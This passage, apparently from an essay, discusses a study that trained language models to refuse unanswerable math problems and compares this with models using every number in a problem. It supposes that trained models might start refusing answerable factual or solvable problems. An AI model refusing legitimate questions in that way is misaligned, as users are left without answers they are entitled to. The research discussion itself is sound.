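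The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused just 4% of the unanswerable word problems after training on the 10% mix, and it learned to refuse often only with a 30% mix. It almost never said "I don't know" to a mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reward. The two instruction-tuned models learned fastest, often within the first 50 training steps, perhaps because they had already learned to refuse in other settings.

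The new habit also appeared outside mathematics. On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, the base Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. The model may have learned from the exercises to recognize unanswerable questions in general, or it may have started to refuse factual questions of every kind. The study's tests can't distinguish between these explanations because all of their answerable questions were mathematical.

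### Is assuming an answer like assuming relevance?

The assumptions that every problem can be solved and that every fact is needed could arise in a similar way. Training never rewards a model for refusing if all the problems are solvable, or for leaving out a fact if all the facts are needed. It does penalize the model for wrongly giving up or ignoring a number, so the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to always answer and use every number.

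The captain's-age problem shows that two assumptions can be closely linked. A child who adds the numbers of sheep and goats to get the captain's age assumes both that the question has an answer and that those numbers must lead to it.

The two cases differ in how often those mistakes arise. Competition problems are hard enough that a model is often unsure whether it can solve them, and the prompt invited it to say so, so there were many refusals to penalize in training. A capable model rarely leaves out a needed number in an ordinary exercise, so the pressure toward using everything should be weaker. Refusing is also a single recognizable response, which training can suppress in all prompts at once. Ignoring a fact has no standard phrase like that, and a model has to decide again in each prompt which facts to ignore.

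So the refusal study makes it more plausible that a regularity in exercises can become a habit, but it doesn't estimate how strong the relevance assumption should be. Training on solvable problems was only part of the reason the model answered unanswerable problems instead of refusing, because the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was already answering 70% of the unanswerable word problems before Shi, Zhao and Song trained it.

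The remedy may not transfer to problems with unneeded facts either. "I don't know" is the right response to the question about the captain's age, but the kiwi problem has an answer, and a model that has learned to refuse could still subtract the five small kiwis. Or it might refuse because the problem doesn't say whether small kiwis count. Testing this study's models on GSM-NoOp problems would show whether learning to notice missing facts helps a model recognize unneeded ones.
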